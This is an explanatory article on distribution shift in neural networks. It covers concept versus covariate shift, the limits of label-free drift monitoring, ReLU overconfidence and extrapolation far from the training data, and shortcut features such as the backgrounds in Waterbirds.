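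Tests on recordings almost completely missed some of these failures. The three-frame network trained on fast laps had nearly the same error on recordings at both speeds, but more than twice as many collisions when driving at the slower one. Tampuu and colleagues explain that all the networks tended to steer too little, which happened to suit the slow recordings. Researchers often test real cars at reduced speed for safety, so they may underestimate a network that would drive well at normal speed.

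To study the effect of frame spacing, the researchers compared the networks' hidden-layer activity at the two speeds. In 72% to 93% of comparisons, depending on the network and the measure, a random input from the new speed produced activity farther from the training activity than a random input from the familiar speed did. The difference remained when they simulated faster driving by skipping every other frame of the slow recordings, so lighting and motion blur could not be the only causes. In Roosild's version of this test, the correct steering was almost unchanged and the steering error rose only from 0.071 to 0.077. The unfamiliar spacing alone therefore seems to have slightly reduced accuracy on recordings.

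However, the speed experiment does not clearly show that the right answer changed. Human steering was jerky, so the researchers had a "teacher" network drive the car for both sets of recordings. The teacher received one frame at a time and therefore gave identical frames the same steering at either speed. The recordings could differ only in which views they contained, for example because the car took bends along a different path. The one-frame networks may have failed because some views were unfamiliar, which is covariate shift.

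The team's experiment on computing delay gives clearer evidence. The researchers recorded a person driving the car and trained networks to predict the steering some time after each frame. They then added pauses between the network's calculation and the steering command. A network trained to predict steering 100 milliseconds ahead drove at about the original speed with total computing delays of 49 and 74 milliseconds. With a delay of only 24 milliseconds, it could not complete a lap without a collision at any speed.

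A faster computer would therefore have made this car crash, because the right command for a frame depended on the delay, which the frame does not show. Longer delays also meant fewer steering decisions per second, which complicates the comparison, but the lower rate cannot explain a failure at the shortest delay.

### How often right answers change in tabular data

Hidden conditions are likely to matter more in tables of data than in photographs. People usually label a photograph from what it shows, so the network receives most of the information that determined the label. A table may have only a few columns about each person and leave out much of what determines their income or health. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) uses this to explain why changes in P(y|x) are common in tables and changes in P(x) are common in images.

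Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, tested the idea on five collections of American census and traffic data. They trained models in one place or year, tested them in another, and divided the loss of accuracy into a part due to the change in P(x) and a part due to the change in P(y|x). To separate the two, they used an intermediate set of inputs that are reasonably common in both settings. For example, a model might be right on 90% of all cases in the original place and 88% of the shared inputs. With the new place's answers, it might be right on 78% of the same shared inputs and 76% of all cases there. The 10-point drop on the shared inputs is due to the change in P(y|x), and the other 4 points are due to the change in P(x).

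Here are six of their comparisons:

| Prediction | Trained on → tested on | Accuracy lost | Share due to P(y\|x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Recent change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
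| Severe traffic accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

The model lost more than 8 points in 169 comparisons. Liu and colleagues attribute over half the loss to changes in P(y|x) in 87% of these, although their introduction gives the figure as 80%. Changes in P(y|x) therefore caused most of the large losses in these data, but the count doesn't show that such changes are more frequent overall, because it leaves out comparisons with small losses. Most of the comparisons were between places, and in the one comparison between years that they show, changes in P(x) mattered more.

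Later work does not settle the question. Reddy and colleagues report more concept shift than covariate shift in eight collections, but their numbers cannot be right. They measure concept shift by how much the environment reveals about the answer once the input is known. For a yes-or-no answer this cannot exceed one bit, yet seven of their eight values are close to two.

Jin and colleagues analysed 680 repetitions of psychology experiments at 65 sites and reached a different conclusion. They measured each shift relative to the quantity's normal variation and found that the shift in P(y|x) was usually smaller than the shift in P(x).

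The two findings can both be true because they measure different things. Suppose a participant's age, education and other recorded traits explain only 4% of the variance in an outcome. If the total standard deviation is 1, the explained part has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the rest about 0.98. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations in the explained part moves the average outcome by only 0.06, while a shift of 0.2 standard deviations in the rest moves it by about 0.2. The shift in P(y|x) is then smaller by the measure that Jin and colleagues use, but it moves the average outcome more than three times as far.

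They also limit their conclusion to carefully repeated studies, in which sites differ in many small, accidental ways. They would not expect it to hold if one study recruited students and the next only middle-aged people. It would not hold for the steering example either, where only one condition changes and the frames stay the same.

### Why input monitoring and importance weighting fail

Operators often monitor a model by checking whether its inputs or outputs have changed. In the steering example, the frames are the same as before, and the model is a fixed function of the frame, so its answers and confidence scores are the same too. No statistic calculated from the frames, answers or scores can reveal that most of the answers are now wrong. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states more generally that, without labels, a detector can find a change in P(y|x) only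 if P(x) changes as well.

In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) illustrates this with 1.37 million loans made over 11 years. He altered the data in several ways and tracked four statistics covering the loan features and the model's scores, uncertainty and confidence. When he changed only the outcomes, all four stayed exactly the same, because none of them is calculated from the outcomes.

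Solozobov suggests that disagreement between several models could reveal concept shift. But if the models are fixed, their disagreement depends only on the inputs, so, like input monitors, it misses concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Input monitors can also raise false alarms. Solozobov cites a study of supply chain models in which every test found a statistically significant change in the data, but none of the changes mattered in practice.

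Input monitoring can still help when a condition also affects the input, as speed affects the spacing of video frames. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) notes that detectors that don't use labels rely on P(x) and P(y|x) often changing together. The psychology experiments support this assumption for careful repetitions, where larger shifts in P(x) tended to come with larger shifts in P(y|x).

Importance weighting, a standard correction for covariate shift, fails for a similar reason. It gives each training example the weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), so that inputs that are more common in deployment count for more. If P(y|x) is the same in both places and the training data cover all the deployment inputs, the weighted training loss equals the risk in deployment:

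R_Q(f) = E_P[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)]

Here ℓ is the loss on one example and E_P is the average over training data. The pedestrian detector's share of night images rose from 5% to 40%, so each night image gets a weight of 8 and each day image about 0.63. The weighted accuracy is 81%, the same as the detector's accuracy in use.

In the steering example, the frame is equally common in training and use, so every weight is 1. Weighting therefore leaves the predicted accuracy at 73%, when the true figure is 17%. The weights correct for how often each input appears, but the answers still come from the training data.

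Jin and colleagues tested this kind of correction on real data by predicting each site's result from another site's. They adjusted for traits such as age, gender, education and income, and calculated ranges that should have contained the new result 95% of the time but did so less often. In some cases these ranges did worse than ranges that ignored the differences between sites, because the adjustment made the predictions look more certain than they were.

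### What new labels or a measurement of c can fix

A few labelled cases from deployment are enough to reveal a large change. The steering model was wrong in 27% of training cases. At that rate, it would make seven or more mistakes in ten cases only about 0.6% of the time, compared with about 93% of the time at the new rate of 83%. Reliably detecting a small change, such as a rise from 27% to 30%, would take well over a thousand labelled cases.

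The right answers may arrive late. According to Solozobov, they typically take 30 to 180 days for card fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. When an expert can provide the answer sooner, having them label only a sample of cases keeps the cost down.

Labelled data can also improve the model, especially if developers collect them where the answers have changed most. For the income model that moved from California to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues found the largest changes among college-educated people in business, education and similar work. Adding 250 people from this group to the training data helped more than adding 250 chosen at random from Puerto Rico. The researchers needed some labelled Puerto Rican data to identify the group.

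Retraining without measuring c can reduce errors under the new conditions but increase them if the old conditions return. A steering model retrained on the new mix of speeds would make the correction and be right 83% of the time. Because it would give the same answer to the frame at every speed, it would be wrong 73% of the time if low speeds became common again.

Giving the model the car's speed solves this. The model can then make the correction at high speed, where it is right 90% of the time, and decline at low speed, where that is right 80% of the time. Its accuracy is 81% on the training mix and 89% in use. Even if the car cannot supply its speed in use, the developer can apply importance weights based on c, provided the training data include it and the new mix is known. Weighting fast examples by 9 and slow ones by 1/9 correctly estimates that the correction is right 83% of the time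 in use.

An imperfect clue can help almost as much. Suppose 80% of fast frames are blurred but only 10% of slow ones are. The best model for the training data then corrects when the frame is blurred and declines otherwise, which is right 74% of the time at either speed. The clue raises accuracy from 73% to 74% in training and from 17% to 74% in use.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they added people's ability to speak English to the income data. Accuracy barely changed in California, from 81.7% to 81.8%, but rose from 71.4% to 79.7% in Puerto Rico. Most Californians in the training data presumably spoke English well enough that the column added little information about their income. A developer who kept only the columns that improved accuracy in California would probably have left it out. But adding English ability didn't help everywhere, as it made no significant difference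 when the researchers tested the California model in South Dakota.

Adding more columns does not always help. Reddy and colleagues compared models that used only clear causes of the outcome, models that also used plausible causes, and models that used every available column. In new environments, a neural network's average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 73.8% when plausible causes were added, then fell slightly to 73.3% with every column. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, rose from 69.9% to 76.7% and then to 77.0%, so plausible causes produced nearly all of its improvement.

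Measuring the right condition can also create a new problem. Tampuu and colleagues suggest giving a driving network the car's speed as an input, but warn that this can cause the "inertia problem". In recordings of human driving, a stationary car usually stays stationary in the next moment. A network that controls the accelerator can learn this pattern and fail to start the car again after it stops.

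## What a network outputs far from its training data

A trained network returns an answer for any input of the right size, even static noise. Two results about these answers seem to conflict. One is a proof that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as an input moves farther from the training data in almost any direction. In experiments, however, outputs moved towards a fixed and usually cautious default as inputs became less familiar.

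### Finitely many affine regions

A ReLU unit is on when it passes on the sum it receives, and off when it outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, each layer only multiplies its inputs by constants and adds, so the network reduces to a single affine function of the input x, Vx + a. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, note that this also holds for networks with convolutional layers, connections that skip layers, and max or average pooling.

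The invented pedestrian network in the fog example has two such units, one for edges and one for brightness, so it has four patterns. Its output s is again the gap between the logits for "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian":

| Edge unit | Brightness unit | Output s |
|---|---|---|
| on | off | 20 × (wall − coat) − 5 |
| off | on | 5 − 5 × (coat + wall) |
| on | on | 15 × wall − 25 × coat |
| off | off | 0 |

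Each pattern applies in one region of the plane of possible coat and wall values. A first-layer unit switches along a straight line, or along a flat boundary when there are more than two inputs. Units in later layers also have flat boundaries as long as the earlier units do not switch. Each region is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, so it is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A network with N units has at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite but can be very large.

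Since finitely many regions cover an infinite space, some of them must extend to infinity. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it along a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot return to one it has left. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one and stays there, and from then on a single affine function determines the output.

### Why confidence approaches 100%

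In that last region, the logit of class k is

f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k is the row of V that belongs to class k. Each logit is now a straight line in α, with slope v_k · x. If one class has a steeper slope than all the others, its lead over each of them grows in proportion to α. Softmax exponentiates these leads, so the confidence in that class tends to 1. Hein and colleagues prove that this happens along almost every ray, provided that no region has two classes with identical rows. The exceptions are directions in which two classes tie exactly for the steepest slope, and such directions make up a negligible share of the space.

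Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits starts at zero and grows by 0.5 per unit of distance α. The confidence is then 1/(1 + e^(−0.5α)), which is 62% at a distance of 1, 99.3% at 10 and 99.995% at 20. A different starting gap only changes the distance at which the network reaches a given confidence. If the gap starts at −3, the network predicts the other class up to a distance of 6, then switches and reaches 99.3% at 16. Dividing all logits by a constant greater than 1, a common way of reducing overconfidence, only increases the distance required. With a constant of 10, the network in the first example reaches 99.3% at a distance of 100 instead of 10.

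The condition about identical rows is mild but can fail. In one outer region of the pedestrian network, both units are off, so the output is always 0 and the confidence stays at 50%. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would behave like this in every outer region, and they know of no way to enforce it.

An input can also be extreme in just one feature, such as a single laboratory value in an otherwise ordinary patient record. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) proves that, under similar conditions on the slopes, a ReLU classifier's predicted probabilities approach fixed values as one feature grows without limit. If the slopes for that feature differ between classes, the probability of one class again approaches 100%. Averaging several networks does not remove the problem, because each network's prediction still settles. If three of five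 networks settle on one class and two on another, the average confidence stays at 60% however extreme the value becomes.

### Radial basis functions and other designs

A radial basis function (RBF) network behaves in the opposite way. Its logits are sums of bumps centred on the training inputs x₁, …, x_N:

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Far from every training input, all the bumps are close to zero. The logits are then nearly equal, and each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues calculate how far is far enough. Every probability lies within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training input satisfies

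r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

where A is the largest total difference between the bump weights of two classes. With ten classes, A = 100, γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.64 is enough to keep every class between 9% and 11%.

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) builds on a formula by Domingos for smooth models trained with very small gradient steps. The formula expresses the output for a new input as the untrained model's output plus a weighted sum over the training examples. A training example counts for more if the same changes to the model's weights would alter its output on that example and on the new input in the same way. Two inputs can therefore be far apart in pixels but close by this measure.

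The influence of each training example fades with distance in an RBF network but can grow in a ReLU network. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) study infinitely wide networks, for which this kind of formula is exact. They prove that some training sets make a ReLU network's outputs unbounded, but that one layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the expected output within a finite bound for every input. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers in a layer for each input so that they have a fixed average and spread.

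A bounded output can still be wrong. Ziomek and colleagues fitted small networks to points from a wave, a straight line and a parabola. Outside the data, the networks without layer normalisation continued the local trend, while the outputs of those with it soon levelled off, which is wrong for a straight line. The guarantee of bounded outputs also depends on how training chooses the weights, because among the weight settings that fit the data equally well, some give arbitrarily large outputs even with layer normalisation.

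Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) note in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation bounds a classifier's logits, so its confidence cannot come arbitrarily close to 100%. Confidence can still be very high, since a logit gap of 10 already gives 99.995%. Batch normalisation, which rescales with averages saved from the training data, does not bound the logits.

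Rashid and colleagues instead add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Its logit depends on the squares of the last hidden layer's features, so it eventually outgrows logits that depend on the features themselves. They prove that confidence in the original classes therefore cannot approach 100% far from the training data. However, the proof covers only the limit as distance grows to infinity. Suppose that at distance α, one original logit is 0.5α, the other is 0 and the extra one is 0.01α². Confidence in the first class still climbs to 99.8% at a distance of 25, and the extra class becomes the most likely only beyond 50. To make the extra class useful closer to the data, they also train it on a separate collection of OOD images.

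### What happens with real images

The high-confidence theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1. The longest possible colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is pure white and has a length of √3,072, or about 55. An image of uniform random noise already has a length of about 32, so it can't be scaled up much. Hein and colleagues state that, for this reason, their theorem does not apply directly to images.

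The researchers started with images of random noise and multiplied each one by the smallest factor that produced 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the allowed range, so the researchers forced the values back into it. At least 98.7% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence. Inputs within the allowed range can therefore produce extreme confidence too, although few cameras would record images like these.

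More ordinary OOD images gave less extreme results. This table shows the average confidence of two CIFAR-10 networks, one with standard training and one that Hein and colleagues also trained to be unsure about noise:

| Input | Standard training | Also trained on noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 11.2% |
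| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% |

The standard network was less confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but its confidence was still far above the 10% that would indicate complete uncertainty among ten classes. It was also more confident on noise and house numbers than on the everyday objects of CIFAR-100, which resemble its training images more closely. The extra training almost removed the confidence on noise but did not reduce it on CIFAR-100. The theorem still applied after this training, and scaling noise by a median factor of 45.3 produced 99.9% confidence.

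### Reversion to the optimal constant solution

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that such drops in confidence are part of a more general pattern. They found that a network's outputs tend to move towards the optimal constant solution as inputs become more OOD. This constant is the single output that minimises the training loss for a model that ignores its input.

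They trained networks on eight datasets. Seven contained images of subjects such as everyday objects, faces and skin lesions, and one contained Amazon reviews. The OOD inputs included corrupted photographs, sketches of familiar classes, unfamiliar subtypes of those classes, and data from patients in another country. The networks included convolutional networks and a Transformer, trained with three different losses.

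The researchers scored how far a collection of images was from the training data by training a linear classifier to tell the two collections apart, using image features from a separate network trained on ImageNet. The OOD score is the average probability the classifier assigns to the correct source for the new images. A score of 0.5 means the classifier cannot distinguish the collections, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. For networks that output probabilities, the researchers measured the distance between the output and the constant solution by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. This distance generally shrank as the OOD score rose.

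The score measures how easily a classifier can separate two datasets, which does not always reflect how unfamiliar the new one is. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a subset of training examples that share one feature could score highly even though the network handles them well. The score also cannot exceed 1, so it cannot distinguish far inputs from much farther ones. The result for reviews is less convincing than the others because the researchers kept only the new reviews that the model had misclassified. Classifiers are usually less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the average output towards the constant.

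### How the input's signal fades

Kang and colleagues explain the pattern by pointing to the network's weight matrices, which after training respond strongly to only a few directions in each layer's features. The features of familiar inputs lie mostly along these directions, while those of OOD inputs do less. Multiplying by the weights therefore produces smaller numbers for OOD inputs, and this shrinkage compounds from layer to layer. By the last layers, little of the input remains, and the constants that the network adds at each layer mostly determine the output. When the researchers set the features near the end of the network to zero, the output closely matched the optimal constant solution.

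For cross-entropy, this constant is the list of class shares in the training data. If 70% of the examples belong to class A, 20% to B and 10% to C, the best fixed output is 70%, 20% and 10%. Its average loss is 0.80, compared with 1.10 for equal probabilities. Suppose the network's constants alone produce these shares, and an input adds a signal to the logit for C:

| Signal for C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
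| 5 | 4.4% | 1.3% | 94.3% |
| 1 | 59.7% | 17.1% | 23.2% |
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 10% |

As the signal fades, confidence falls from 94% to about 44% at a signal of about 1.95, where A and C tie. The answer then changes from C to A, and confidence rises to 70%.

This default is cautious only if the classes are balanced, as they are in many benchmarks. If 95% of the training scans show healthy patients and 5% show a disease, the constant output is "healthy" with 95% confidence. The network could then confidently label a scan from a faulty machine as healthy because it had extracted almost nothing from the scan.

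The loss function determines the network's default output, so a developer can choose a safer default. Kang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 to predict the reward for each possible answer. The reward was 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so the constant solution favours declining. As the researchers added noise to the images, this network declined more and more often. A standard classifier almost never declined, because declining was never the right answer in its training.

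They also report two exceptions. Adversarial inputs, handwritten digits that the researchers had altered slightly to mislead the classifier, produced larger features than ordinary digits and outputs farther from the constant. In a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, predictions moved towards the constant when the researchers blurred the photographs, but away from it when they replaced random pixels with noise. The network predicted higher ages on the noisy photographs, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

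### Distance, dimension and direction

In their theorem, Hein and colleagues keep an input's direction fixed and let its length grow without limit. In their experiments, Kang and colleagues mostly change the direction, while the length stays within the range of valid images or texts. Their mathematical analysis covers only inputs with a length of at most 1.

One simple network can show both effects. If a ReLU network has no added constants, multiplying the input by α multiplies every logit by α. Suppose the gap between two logits grows by 0.5 per unit of length in a familiar direction, but by only 0.05 in an unfamiliar one:

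| Length of input | Confidence in familiar direction | Confidence in unfamiliar direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.3% | 62% |
| 20 | 99.995% | 73% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99.3% |

At a length of 10 or 20, the network is much less confident on the unfamiliar input, as in the experiments. But as length increases along either direction, confidence approaches 100%, as it must under the theorem.

High dimension makes the first effect more likely. If a layer responds to only 30 of 3,072 directions, a random input passing through it keeps about a tenth of its length, because √(30/3,072) is about 0.1. With one or two inputs, there are few or no directions for the weights to filter out. Real OOD images are not random directions, though. House numbers contain edges and shapes that also occur in CIFAR-10, which may explain why the confidence on them fell only to 80%. Adversarial inputs are the other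 extreme, because an attacker looks for the directions that produce the strongest response from the weights.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, also attribute the difference partly to dimension, but they add that softmax keeps outputs between 0 and 1 and that normalisation bounds the values inside the network. Neither of these two factors is a full explanation, because a softmax output can still approach 100%, and Kang and colleagues found similar behaviour in networks with and without normalisation. Rocha and colleagues also warn that reversion can be the more dangerous failure, because a plausible average attracts less suspicion than an absurdly large number.

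### Networks fitted to simple curves

When a network predicts a number from a few inputs, its output far from the training data usually follows a straight line rather than returning to a constant. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that ReLU networks became almost perfectly linear along rays from the origin soon after leaving the training data. The finite number of linear regions in a ReLU network guarantees only that this happens eventually. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, they proved that the gap between the slope and its final value shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the distance along the ray.

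How a network extrapolates also depends on where the training data lie relative to the origin. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, analyses the reverse case, in which the training data lie extremely far from the origin and the new input lies near it. A very wide ReLU network then follows a quadratic curve around the origin. Shifting all the inputs by a constant can therefore change how the network extrapolates, even though the inputs still contain the same information.

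Rocha and colleagues trained networks with 64 hidden units on x² between −3 and 3. All of them fitted the curve closely inside that range and departed from it outside, in ways that depended on the activation function:

- With ReLU, the network continued with roughly the slope it had at the edge, which is about 6. The line 6x − 9 reaches 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36, and 171 at x = 30, where the true value is 900.
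- With the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off on both sides, the outputs flattened at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other.
- With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU used in many Transformers, the outputs grew roughly linearly on both sides. They were between 1,100 and 1,200 at x = ±200, where the true value is 40,000.

With squared error as the loss, the optimal constant solution is the average training answer, which is 3 here. All three networks moved away from it. In a further test of 15 GELU networks of different widths, one network's output returned to its constant term on one side, but the outputs of the other 14 kept growing on both sides.

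The same researchers report that a ReLU network extrapolates |x| almost perfectly, because the function is two straight lines and the training range includes the corner between them. They say that extrapolating this well requires a network that can represent the true function exactly and training data that include every corner. A network trained on only three teeth of a 50-tooth sawtooth curve has no data from which to learn the other 47, even if it could represent all 50.

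### Why data inside a range do not settle what lies outside

Even a perfect fit inside the training range leaves open how the function continues. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, illustrate this with sin(x) and the polynomial

x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!

Between −π and π, the sine and the polynomial never differ by more than 0.007. The sine is 0 at both 2π and 3π, but the polynomial is about 11.9 at 2π and almost 800 at 3π.

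The researchers trained a network with five hidden layers on sin(x) between −π and π. Its error was 0.3% inside this range and 155.9% between π and 3π. They measured error relative to the average size of the right answer, so always outputting zero would give an error of 100%. Measured against the polynomial, the network's error was 100.6%, so its output outside the training range matched neither function.

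When the same kind of network received sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs instead of x, its error outside the range fell to 0.3%. These inputs place every value of x on a circle that the training data cover, so values outside the range are no longer OOD in this representation. But this works only if the true function repeats. If the polynomial had been the true function, the error would have been 99.8%.

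Pretraining can supply such an assumption without anyone stating it. TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, continued the sine with an error of 8.9% from the raw values alone. When given values of the polynomial, it continued them as a sine too.

Aguilar and colleagues also prove a limit on what noisy data can reveal. Suppose two candidate functions differ by ε on average (as a root mean square) within the training range, and the n measurements have noise with standard deviation σ. For any method that chooses between the candidates, its chance of being right when one of them is true is at most

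Φ(√n ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the other candidate, the chance may be higher. For the sine and the polynomial, ε is about 0.0014. With a noise level of 0.1, the limit is 59% for 1,000 measurements and about 99% for 100,000. More data can therefore separate these two functions eventually. But if two functions are identical inside the range and differ only outside it, ε is zero and the limit stays at 50% for any amount of data.

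A few measurements outside the range of the training data can be far more useful than many inside it. At x = 5, the sine is −0.96 and the polynomial is 0.09. This difference is ten times the noise, so one measurement there would almost certainly be enough to tell which function is correct.

This limit does not explain the network's failure on the sine, because that experiment had no noise. The exact values were enough to tell the sine from the polynomial, but the trained network followed neither. A network can fit its data well and still fail to identify the rule behind them, even when the data are sufficient to identify it.

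Another experiment shows that a network can extrapolate badly even when given the right representation. The functions x² and 4^(x−1) agree at x = 1 and x = 2 and stay close in between, but at x = 10 they are 100 and 262,144. The researchers trained models on noisy values of x² between 1 and 2 and tested them up to 10. A network that received x directly had an error of 85.1%. Taking logarithms of both x and the answer turns x² into a straight line, and a linear fit to the logarithms had an error of 3.2%. A network given the same logarithms still had an error of 83.3%, because it did not continue the line.

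In *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) suggest combining large networks with symbolic models, which use explicit formulas. A formula extrapolates well only if it is the right one, so this approach also relies on an assumption about what happens outside the data.

### When theory guarantees stable extrapolation

Theorists can guarantee accurate extrapolation if they sufficiently restrict the functions a network might have to learn. Xu and colleagues prove that a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer learns a linear function everywhere, given enough data, if the training inputs surround the origin in every direction. In their experiments, errors outside the training data were much larger when that data had one input fixed or some inputs limited to negative values. They suggest that missing combinations of features can cause the same problem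 in images, for example if camels appear only in deserts.

*Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) proves guarantees for a much larger class, the holomorphic functions, which remain smooth when their inputs are complex numbers. This class includes the solutions of many equations in physics and engineering. Standard bounds on OOD error add a penalty for the distance between the training and deployment distributions. More training data do not reduce this penalty, so the bounds are of little use for large shifts. The paper's bounds instead shrink towards zero with more data, apart from a term for noise, and they hold for any deployment distribution within a stated range, even one that lies entirely outside the training data.

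How far a function can be extrapolated depends on how smooth it is. With one input and a training range from −1 to 1, polynomials can extrapolate to ω if

ω + √(ω² − 1) < ρ

where ρ measures how far the function remains holomorphic among the complex numbers. The function 1/(1 + x²) is smooth for every real x, but its denominator is zero at the imaginary numbers i and −i. This makes ρ equal to 1 + √2, so the guarantee ends at ω = √2, or about 1.41. The sine has no such points, so in principle exact data from any interval determine it everywhere.

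Data are rarely exact, and small errors can grow enormously outside the training range. A degree-9 polynomial can stay between −1 and 1 throughout that range and still reach 3,880,899 at x = 3. Limiting this growth requires simpler polynomials, and the error then shrinks much more slowly as data are added.

Adcock and colleagues find that this trade-off is less severe for functions of many inputs if the functions become increasingly smooth in their later inputs. Stable extrapolation can then improve with more data at the same rate as prediction inside the training range, up to a constant factor. They call this a "blessing of high dimensionality".

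The condition quickly becomes stricter as the range grows. For errors that shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n with n training examples, a certain measure of the function's total roughness must be below 36% of a fixed limit if every input's range grows by 10%, and below 2% of that limit if every range doubles.

The researchers also tested networks on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and on simulated fluid flow. Errors outside the training distribution fell steadily with more data, though more slowly than errors inside it. However, the proofs cover networks that the researchers built to imitate polynomials, and these networks differ considerably from those in common use. The proofs also assume that the correct output is a number that varies smoothly with the input. They do not apply directly to image classification, where the correct label changes abruptly from one class to another.

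## Shortcut features and models that agree only on test data

A network can fit its training data using a shortcut feature, which predicts the answer in that data but not where people use the model. One example is the X-ray network that may have recognised the hospital instead of the pneumonia. Ordinary training doesn't discourage shortcuts, because the loss depends only on how well the network predicts the training answers, whichever features it uses.

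### A background that matches 95% of the labels

Suppose a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the two are equally common. The bird's shape always distinguishes them, but the network must combine many pixels to recognise it, while the background is much easier to recognise. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the bird, with waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. In later images, it matches only half the time.

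A model that uses only the background is right whenever the background matches, so its accuracy falls from 95% to 50% after the shift, while a model that uses only the shape remains 100% accurate.

The shape model also has the lower training loss, but gradient descent may not find it. With cross-entropy loss, each example changes the weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. At the start p is 0.5 for every image, so the average push towards using the shape is 0.5. Once the network has learned the background and trusts it with 95% confidence, the average push is only

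0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

The push has fallen by four-fifths before the network has learned much about shape. Most of the remaining loss comes from the 5% of images with the wrong background. A large network can fit these by memorising details of each picture, such as a particular branch, and so reach 100% accuracy on the training images without learning what a waterbird looks like.

A feature that is hard to recognise is also less useful until the network can recognise it reliably. Suppose the network reads the shape correctly in only 80% of images, with errors unrelated to the background. The best way to combine the two features is to weight each by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which gives ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 for the background and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.4 for the shape. The network then follows the background whenever the two disagree, and accuracy still falls from 95% to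 50%. It follows the shape only once it can read the shape correctly more than 95% of the time.

### Birds, hair colour and negation words

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced such a dataset, Waterbirds, made by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

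They also used two existing collections. In one, the network classifies celebrities' hair as blond or dark, and few of the blond celebrities are men. In the other, it classifies a second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. Contradictions in that collection often contain words such as "never" or "nobody", so the network can use those words as a shortcut.

The researchers divided each collection into groups by the right answer and the shortcut feature, and measured accuracy on the group where the network did worst:

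| Task | Smallest group in training | Average test accuracy | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 56 of 4,795 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Blond or dark hair | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Relation between sentences | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Training accuracy was at least 99.9% even in the worst group, so the networks had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that worked for new ones. These failures barely lower the average test score, because waterbirds on land make up only about 1.2% of a test set with the same mix as the training images.

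### Texture and shape

Texture can be a shortcut in ordinary photographs. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes how Geirhos, Bethge and colleagues made images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat's silhouette filled with elephant skin. People almost always named the shape, but four networks tended to name the texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) argues that texture alone could in principle be enough to recognise the objects in ImageNet. If so, a network trained on ImageNet gains little by learning the objects' overall shape.

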